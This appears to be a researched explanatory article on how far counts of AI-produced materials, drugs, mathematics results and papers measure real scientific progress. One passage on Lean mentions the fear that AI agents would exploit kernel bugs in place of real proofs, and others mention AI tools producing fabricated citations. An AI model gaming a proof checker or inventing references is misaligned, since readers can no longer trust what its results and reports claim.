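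Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had mistaken for the ordered targets. Others were mixtures of known compounds, or correctly identified crystals that chemists had already reported. The software had tested whether the X-ray pattern was consistent with the target, but Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that no known material explains the pattern equally well. An independent computer comparison, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found close matches among known crystals for all 43.

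Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab, told Nature that the lab had made the compounds it claimed. He said researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success. In 2026 the team published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the corrected article's title.

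The same 17 days of robot work have yielded counts of 43, 41, 36 and zero. The dispute is mostly over definitions. Working out recipes for 36 of 57 compounds it had no instructions for is impressive for a robot, but the best estimate of how many new compounds chemistry has gained is zero or close to it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 review, recommends that laboratories report attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds separately, which would have prevented much of the confusion.

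### What laboratories have made since

The most informative recent test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026), covered 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. The researchers melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. They counted a prediction as correct only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

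Three of the 34 passed, all platinum compounds. A fourth, of yttrium, cobalt and silicon, formed a new structure that differed from the predicted one. Ten of the others came out as disordered versions of the target, and eleven separated into mixtures of other compounds. Three targets were already known, although Di Gianluca and colleagues had tried to screen out known compounds. In one case, the database labelled a compound "theoretical" even though the catalogue of known crystals contained it.

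Much of the failure was predictable. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. All six targets that formed their predicted structure, new or known, had an estimated probability of disorder of 20% or less. Dropping every target above that level would have removed about half the list and none of the successes. But this cut-off was chosen after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on other targets.

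Di Gianluca and colleagues also collected the results of earlier tests. Gautier and colleagues had the best result, making 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all new. They had stayed within one well-understood chemical family and calculated the competing compounds for each case themselves. Narayan and colleagues used a similar method on sulfides and selenides and made none of 15. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) first scored candidates on whether a laboratory could make them, then made 7 of 16 in three days. Chemists had already reported six of the seven.

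| Test | Candidates tried | Formed, by the testers' own standard | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |

The success rate for new compounds ranges from zero to 94%, so no single rate can convert a database's size into a count of real materials. The rate seems to depend most on how the testers chose their candidates. Each team also used only one or two ways of making compounds, and a crystal that doesn't form in an electric arc might form in a slower process.

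Some predictions have led to materials with a confirmed property. ElementsClaw, an AI agent from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba's research institute and others, screened 2.4 million crystals for superconductivity, the ability to carry current without resistance. It proposed 68,000 candidates, and the team made four and confirmed that all four superconduct (赵, 2026, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*). The main database of superconductors holds only about 2,000 materials after decades of work. Counting every candidate would therefore have suggested a 34-fold increase in known superconductors, when the confirmed increase was 0.2%. The best of the four superconducts only within 6.5°C of absolute zero, too cold for most uses.

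Four successes out of four is encouraging, though a team with 68,000 candidates will naturally start with the likeliest. In a separate project, an international group that included Aalto University in Finland used AI to narrow the search, then calculated, made and confirmed two superconductors, according to *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (朱 and 徐, 2026).

General-purpose language models now propose materials too. The start-up Discovered Materials runs *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark in which models search for insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. The best of seven models found an average of four new materials per run, according to calculations. Across all the models, only one material had a plausible route to being made. The leaderboard labels both counts "Materials Discovered", and the company is still trying to make the proposed materials in its laboratory.

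A crystal that a laboratory can make may still be useless for its intended purpose. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech proposed more than 100 porous solids, all of which other chemists had already made, that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Berend Smit, a computational chemist in Lausanne, told Nature that none was viable for this. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that AI cannot succeed in materials science without deep chemical knowledge, because the field has too little data and synthesis is too complex.

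Most materials scientists who criticise counts of predicted materials still want to use the tools that produce the predictions. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, told Nature she was "completely convinced" that researchers who don't use such methods will soon fall behind.

### Drug candidates and clinical trials

A drug candidate has to work in the human body, and so far the only way to establish that is to test it in people. Companies do this in three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

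| Phase | People | Usual length | What it can show | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Whether the drug is safe, and at what dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether it seems to work, and its side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether it beats the alternative, and is safe at scale | About 25% to 30% |

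Multiplying the shares gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through Phase 3. The FDA then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. AI can shorten the work before Phase 1 by choosing a target protein and designing a molecule to attack it. The trials are much harder to shorten, because the company must find patients who qualify and agree to take part, then wait while the disease takes its course. Testing whether a treatment prevents decline over a year takes at least a year.

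*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the best-known count of AI-derived drugs, found that 75 such molecules had entered trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase 1 and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded. Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is good at finding molecules that behave like drugs, because the Phase 1 rate was well above the industry's historical average. The Phase 2 rate was close to the historical average.

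These samples are small. A 95% confidence interval around 21 out of 24 runs from about 69% to 96%, so it only just includes the FDA's typical 70%. The interval around 4 out of 10 runs from 17% to 69%. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 33% chance of passing Phase 2, would produce four or more successes about 43% of the time. The Phase 1 result may also be partly due to the choice of molecules, because the sample included older drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and doctors often already knew these were safe.

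Passing Phase 1 is little evidence that a drug works, and Phase 2 is the bigger obstacle. A molecule can reach the right protein, at the right dose, without causing harm, and still fail because blocking that protein does nothing for the disease. To do much better than the industry in Phase 2, AI would have to be better at understanding diseases as well as at designing molecules.

Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI both to choose the target of its drug rentosertib, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the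 18 patients on the highest daily dose, and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

A rise in lung function is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. But the trial mainly tested safety, lung function was a secondary measure, and the confidence intervals around the two averages overlap. Some patients also stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The result justifies a larger and longer trial, but it is too early to count rentosertib as a drug that works.

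No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its tracker on 18 November. In June, *谁将摘得“首款上市AI药物”桂冠？* (杜, 2026) treated the first approval anywhere in the world as still to come. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. At least one earlier AI candidate ended in Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2a.

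If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will dispute whether it counts as "AI-discovered". Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulations and machine learning. AI can help to choose a target, design a molecule or predict its behaviour, and nobody has agreed how much help makes a drug qualify. This can bias success rates, because companies have more reason to mention AI when a drug succeeds than when it fails. A list compiled after the results are in will therefore tend to make AI look better than it is. To avoid this, someone would have to list the drugs when they enter trials and follow all of them.

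The absence of approvals is weak evidence against AI drug discovery. At the FDA's usual rates, 75 molecules would eventually lead to four or five successful Phase 3 trials. If AI drugs maintained the Phase 1 and Phase 2 success rates that Jayatunga and colleagues found, and succeeded at the usual rate in Phase 3, the number would be seven or eight. Most of the 75 entered trials too recently to have finished them. A drug that begins Phase 1 in December 2026 would, if all went well, reach the market between about 2029 and 2034. Approvals in the next few years will therefore reflect the AI tools of around 2020, not those of 2026.

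Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that Isomorphic, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised 5 billion dollars this year. He also says he is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in ten years. The money raised measures investors' confidence, and most of the trials that could justify that confidence have not yet produced results.

### Proposed, tested and used

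| | Proposed | Tested | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (AlphaFold) | 241 million structures | Laboratories have determined about 250,000 structures, many of the same protein | 3.4 million database users, including laboratories that build on the predictions |
| Crystals (GNoME) | 381,000 stable crystals | 736 matched crystals that others had made | A guide to making several new caesium compounds |
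| Drugs | 75 molecules in trials by the end of 2023 | 24 had finished Phase 1 and 10 had finished Phase 2 | No approvals by mid-November 2026 |

What the first column is worth depends on the ratios between the columns. The share of proposals that ends up in use is the product of three fractions:

used ÷ proposed = (tested ÷ proposed) × (passed ÷ tested) × (used ÷ passed)

Only the share of tested predictions that succeed measures how good the predictions are. The share tested depends on how many predictions a field can test, and the share of successes in use depends on what people need. Suppose two lists each contain 400,000 predicted crystals, and chemists have made 40 from each, or one in 10,000. If they needed 50 attempts for one list and 4,000 for the other, the success rates are 80% and 1%, so the first list is far better.

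A low overall ratio can therefore reflect a shortage of tests. The A-Lab tried 57 targets in 17 days. At that pace, with no breaks, it would need 311 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once, even if all of them were real. Dividing 736 by 381,000 to get a success rate of 0.2% wrongly treats untested crystals as failures, the opposite mistake to counting all 381,000 as discoveries.

Testing a random sample is enough to estimate how good the whole list is. If chemists drew 100 of GNoME's crystals at random, tried hard to make each one, and succeeded with ten, they could say with 95% confidence that they could make about 5% to 17% of the list, or 21,000 to 66,000 crystals. Two A-Labs could make a first attempt at all 100 in about two weeks, though checking the products properly would take longer.

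The compounds would have to be drawn at random, because chemists otherwise pick the ones that look easiest or most interesting, and their success rate is then a poor guide to the rest. Neither the A-Lab nor Di Gianluca and colleagues chose targets at random. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten at random, but checked them against a catalogue instead of trying to make them.

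## Are counts safer in mathematics, where proofs can be checked by computer?

Mathematicians can test a candidate result much faster than chemists or doctors can, because checking a proof requires no laboratory work or patients. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step. Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked, so mathematicians can use those theorems without proving them again.

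Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the change to the summer of 2026. In early September Anthropic announced that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which spans tens of thousands of pages and which no human had fully understood. The company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. So in mathematics, AI has increased the capacity to check results as well as the number of candidate results.

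Computer checking does little to make a count of mathematics papers more reliable, because most papers still come without Lean code. Nee and colleagues estimated how many papers arXiv's mathematics section would have listed in 2026 if it had kept pace with a weighted mix of 18 other sections, which had tracked it closely up to December 2025. From January to August the section listed 47,127 papers, 11.9% more than the estimate. Contaldi found a larger excess, 27%, probably in part because he compared mathematics with its own past, whereas Nee and colleagues compared it with other sections that were also growing unusually fast. Counts of formal proofs and of solved problems are more reliable than counts of papers, but each has gaps.

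### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a statement, which is the theorem in code, and a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement, because the kernel does not check whether the code matches what the author meant.

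Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious two-line version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the false statement and the failure prompts someone to look at it again. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

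Some results require far more checking by the reader than others. One of OpenAI's October results, on the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A recent statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 such lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong list of groups would have made the theorem false.

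Someone also has to run the code. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's discussion forum that AI-written proofs often don't compile, and that authors may have added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

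The kernel can have bugs too, and AI agents are good at finding them, as Lean's creator reports in de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A bad enough bug would let a false theorem through. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a false theorem would have to get past all of them. One, called con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency, which Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Some people had feared that AI agents would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner writes in Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, that he has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

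A valid formal proof of the right statement shows that a theorem is true, but people still have to judge whether someone had already proved it and whether it matters.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The release led to a series of numbers, all of them correct or nearly correct.

| What people counted | Number | Question it answers |
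|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | How many attempts produced these successes? |
| Manuscripts | 722 | How much is there to read? |
| Problems with a result | 372 | On how many did the model get somewhere? |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's account | about 234 | How many should come off the list of open problems, if the proofs hold? |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 325 | How many contain anything a computer can check? |
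| Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result | about 250 | How many headline claims could a reader accept without reading the proof? |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 | How many fatal errors came to light within a day? |

The first of these numbers comes from OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

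In a laboratory science, 4,000 attempts would be a reason to distrust 372 successes, but a near-perfect test removes that worry for the results that pass it. The failures are still evidence of how capable the model is. Manuscripts without Lean code warrant the usual suspicion.

The 372 results also include both large and small achievements. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes them as either resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% are full solutions and another 27% are solutions of special cases. By that breakdown, the model solved about 6% of the problems it tried and made at least some progress on about 9%.

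The number of manuscripts is the least informative about progress, since the model wrote nearly two for each problem, but it does measure the work left for readers. At the three days per item that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their own agents' output, one person would need about ten working years to read all 722, and 200 specialists would need about two weeks each.

Published figures for the share of manuscripts with formal proofs range from about a third to 45% because people counted different things. Buzzard's 45% covers every manuscript that came with any Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 300 "top-line results" out of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, or 42%. Buzzard also found that in around 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Subtracting those leaves about 250, or 35% of the manuscripts, which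 may be how Quanta arrived at "about a third".

For example, one paper claims a fully general proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the headline result. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the headline result. In mid-November he wrote that nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though he had no reason to expect a mismatch.

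OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawals mean that at least 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts had fatal errors. The share may be higher, because nobody could have read most of them in a day.

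One mistake brought down three papers because they depended on one another, as do others in the release. One manuscript concerns whether any algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, if it has a solution in fractions. Its answer relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of these three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the final result would have an 86% chance. Errors in such a collection cluster, so a small sample of papers could make it look much better or worse than it is.

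### Results that count as one

A count gives every result the same weight. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Three AI results in four months bear on the hypothesis. In August Anthropic's model showed that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, when the previous best proven figure was about 42%. The October release proved that they all lie within a certain distance of the line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

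The October and November results both limit how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the October limit is *x*^(7/8) and the November limit, from the full hypothesis, is *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^24, the October limit is 10^21 and the November limit is 10^12, a billion times smaller. A tally of solved problems would show three successes, although the November proof implies the October result and most of the August one.

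Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading. Breitner describes how the community used con-leche in its rush to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after its release, and within the week there was a 76,000-line version. Without formal proof, a claim of this size would have remained unconfirmed for months or years.

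Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the better-known question of whether P equals NP. The problem involves two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid with *n* rows, computers can find the determinant in roughly *n*³ steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ. With 50 rows, that is about 125,000 steps for the determinant and a million billion for the permanent. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n*.

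The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". It would add one to a count of solved problems and two to a count of proofs.

Even a count limited to the most famous problems depends on definitions. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that these equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who refer to the problem mean the version without such a force, and that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. The Clay institute nevertheless said the problem "has apparently been settled".

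In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of a third Millennium problem. It shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. By the end of that month, AI had helped to solve one, two or two and a half Millennium problems, depending on how they are counted.

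### New to whom?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, and OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts.

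Lean would not have caught this mistake, because a proof from 1980 passes the check as easily as a new one. The model's search was still useful, since a mathematician working on a problem gains almost as much from finding an overlooked solution in an old journal as from a new proof. But the announcement had counted this progress in finding knowledge as progress in producing it.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and other contributors have since kept a public page that grades AI's contributions to Erdős problems. They separate solutions that AI found largely alone from joint work with people, and both from literature searches and translations into Lean. They also distinguish full solutions from partial ones. If someone finds an earlier proof of a problem that AI appeared to have solved first, they move the entry to a different category. A single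 total would hide these distinctions, and any error in it would be an overcount, since nobody knows every old paper.

The grades also have to allow for how quickly AI has changed. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that in January 2026 a software engineer, Neel Somani, pasted an open problem into ChatGPT, had a full solution after 15 minutes, and then formalised it. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Specialists had tried for decades to settle it.

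A new result may still depend on much earlier work. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Lean can list the library theorems a proof uses, but not the papers its ideas came from.

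Earlier releases led to similar disputes. In August, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over how it treated previous work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The company replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on it with AI agents for about a year in a personal collaboration. They proved similar results for two related systems of equations and posted them the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its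 coding agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira do not try to settle who is right.

A count gives full credit for a solved problem to whoever finishes it, so it overstates AI's contribution if most of the ideas already existed. Measuring how much AI sped up a result requires estimating when people would have reached it without AI. For Navier–Stokes with an outside force, that might have been soon, though Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI.

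### Choosing easy problems

A count of open problems solved is easy to inflate, because open problems differ so much in difficulty. Many have stayed open only because hardly anyone tried them, so even a problem's age is a poor guide to how hard it is. Suppose one company's model solves 30% of 1,000 neglected problems and 5% of 100 that specialists have worked on for decades, for a total of 305. A second company has a better model, which solves 20% of the same 100 hard problems, but the company tries only those, so its total is 20. A company could inflate its count further by having AI pose a million new questions, then announcing answers to the easy ones.

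A company can also choose which successes to publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes its August results as "a selection of ten". A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. In October OpenAI published the figure of about 4,000, which allows a rate of 9% to be calculated. Leech and colleagues note that this was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different list of problems could explain a gap that large even if the model had not changed, so none of the three rates is much use for tracking how fast AI is improving.

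The October release was not padded with trivial problems, though. It includes 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems had ranked as most important, and Leech and colleagues judge at least three results to be of the highest theoretical interest. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute search. The AI ranking may be wrong, and important problems are not always difficult, but a company trying to maximise its count would have done better to avoid them.

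Even when nobody cheats, solving problems can also become a less useful sign of progress. Mathematicians prized hard problems partly because solving one usually took new ideas that others could use. In September more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration calling AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), calls OpenAI's papers astonishing and important but mostly impenetrable.

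Avigad and colleagues judge a formal proof by whether people use it. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the team already working on them threw the code away because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. The results were never in serious doubt, so the formal proof by itself added almost nothing. By contrast, other mathematicians have built on the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture and on Anthropic's August result about the zeta function.

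The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about the October release. He writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 could do new things with them. Early signs of this appeared within days. Leech and colleagues found one follow-up paper to the October result on the zeta function and four manuscripts that cite it, all four from the same release.

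## Which measures of progress are hardest to inflate?

The four citations of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function came from OpenAI's own release. Four from unconnected mathematicians would have been much better evidence that the result is useful, although the count would have been the same. We can compare measures by asking what someone would have to do to raise each one without making any progress.

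Five questions help to show how far a measure of progress can be trusted. How hard is it to produce a false unit, such as a paper with an empty finding or a crystal that nobody can make? Who judges whether the unit counts? Is that judge independent, meaning that the judge gains nothing by approving the unit and doesn't rely on the author's own data or AI model? How long does the judgement take? Does a shortage of judges, laboratories or patients hold the measure down? A measure is easy to inflate if false units are easy to produce or the judge is weak or biased. If judging is slow or short of capacity, the measure can stay flat while science speeds up.

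Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend checking a measure with a negative control, which means running the whole procedure on cases where the answer should be no and counting how often it comes out as yes. To check peer review, for example, researchers would submit papers with planted errors. Hardly anyone has run such controls on the usual measures, so most of the evidence about those measures is indirect.

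### Passing peer review

False papers are now easy to produce. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that an AI agent can write a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, without a person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. The paper still has to convince reviewers, usually two or three.

At least one AI-written paper has scored well in a controlled test of peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that picks a question in machine learning, runs experiments on a computer and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which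 ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short.

The team had planned to withdraw the papers, so the workshop organisers never made a final decision. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that the organisers could still have rejected the successful paper. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would have received about two acceptances on average. People also selected the system's most promising ideas and drafts at each stage.

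The team's own researchers thought one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. So the reviewers were probably right to accept an AI paper at the workshop level, rather than fooled by it. The experiment also dates from early 2025, before the agents of 2026.

Published papers are better evidence that weak work gets through. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and found nine, including NHANES, on which the number of papers had risen far above its earlier trend. Journals published 23,005 papers on the nine in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than the trend predicted. The number of genomics papers, used as a comparison, rose only 1.4-fold. For one US public health database, the share of titles containing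 the word "trends" rose from 20% to 69%. Some of the extra papers may be sound, since researchers also use a dataset more when it becomes easier to use.

Reviewers also miss errors that software could catch. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a start-up that sells AI-detection software, analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found invented references in at least 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had assessed each of those papers.

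Careful reviewers often disagree too. In 2021 NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. According to Yamada and colleagues, one committee accepted 48% of the papers the other accepted and 17% of those the other rejected. The ratio of these rates, about 2.8, is a likelihood ratio like the ones used for scientific tests. A paper's acceptance is therefore only modest evidence that a second group of experts would accept it, and even weaker evidence that its findings are true.

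Yamada and colleagues also built an AI reviewer. Its average accuracy on accepted and rejected papers was 66%, the same as the human committees', but it was much more lenient. Among 2025 ICLR papers, it accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected, a ratio of only 1.6. A journal that relied on this reviewer would publish many more papers, and acceptance would be weaker evidence of quality.

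Conferences are still interested in AI reviewers because human reviewers are scarce. AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

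In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. Nearly half of the committee members who responded thought the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, and they rated how good a review seemed, which is easier to judge than whether it was right.

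More recent AI reviewers may be better. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. On 119 articles at BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

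Even if AI reviews are better, the number of accepted papers may become a worse measure of progress. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, a newsletter about AI in science, describes a benchmark that works like a negative control, with 357 errors planted in real papers. The share that AI reviewers caught differed by 50 percentage points depending on the model. In another experiment, a single change to the instructions made AI reviewers accept more than four times as many of the same published papers. An editor could therefore change the number of accepted papers by changing the model or the instructions. Authors can also adapt to an AI reviewer, and Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which papers got better AI reviews without better evidence.

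### Citations

Adding a citation takes one line of text, and only reviewers, who seldom look sources up, have to approve it. In 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers* in The Lancet. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 to nonexistent papers in 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those articles.

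About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the software that flagged the references had a precision of 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be genuine. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes by people who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

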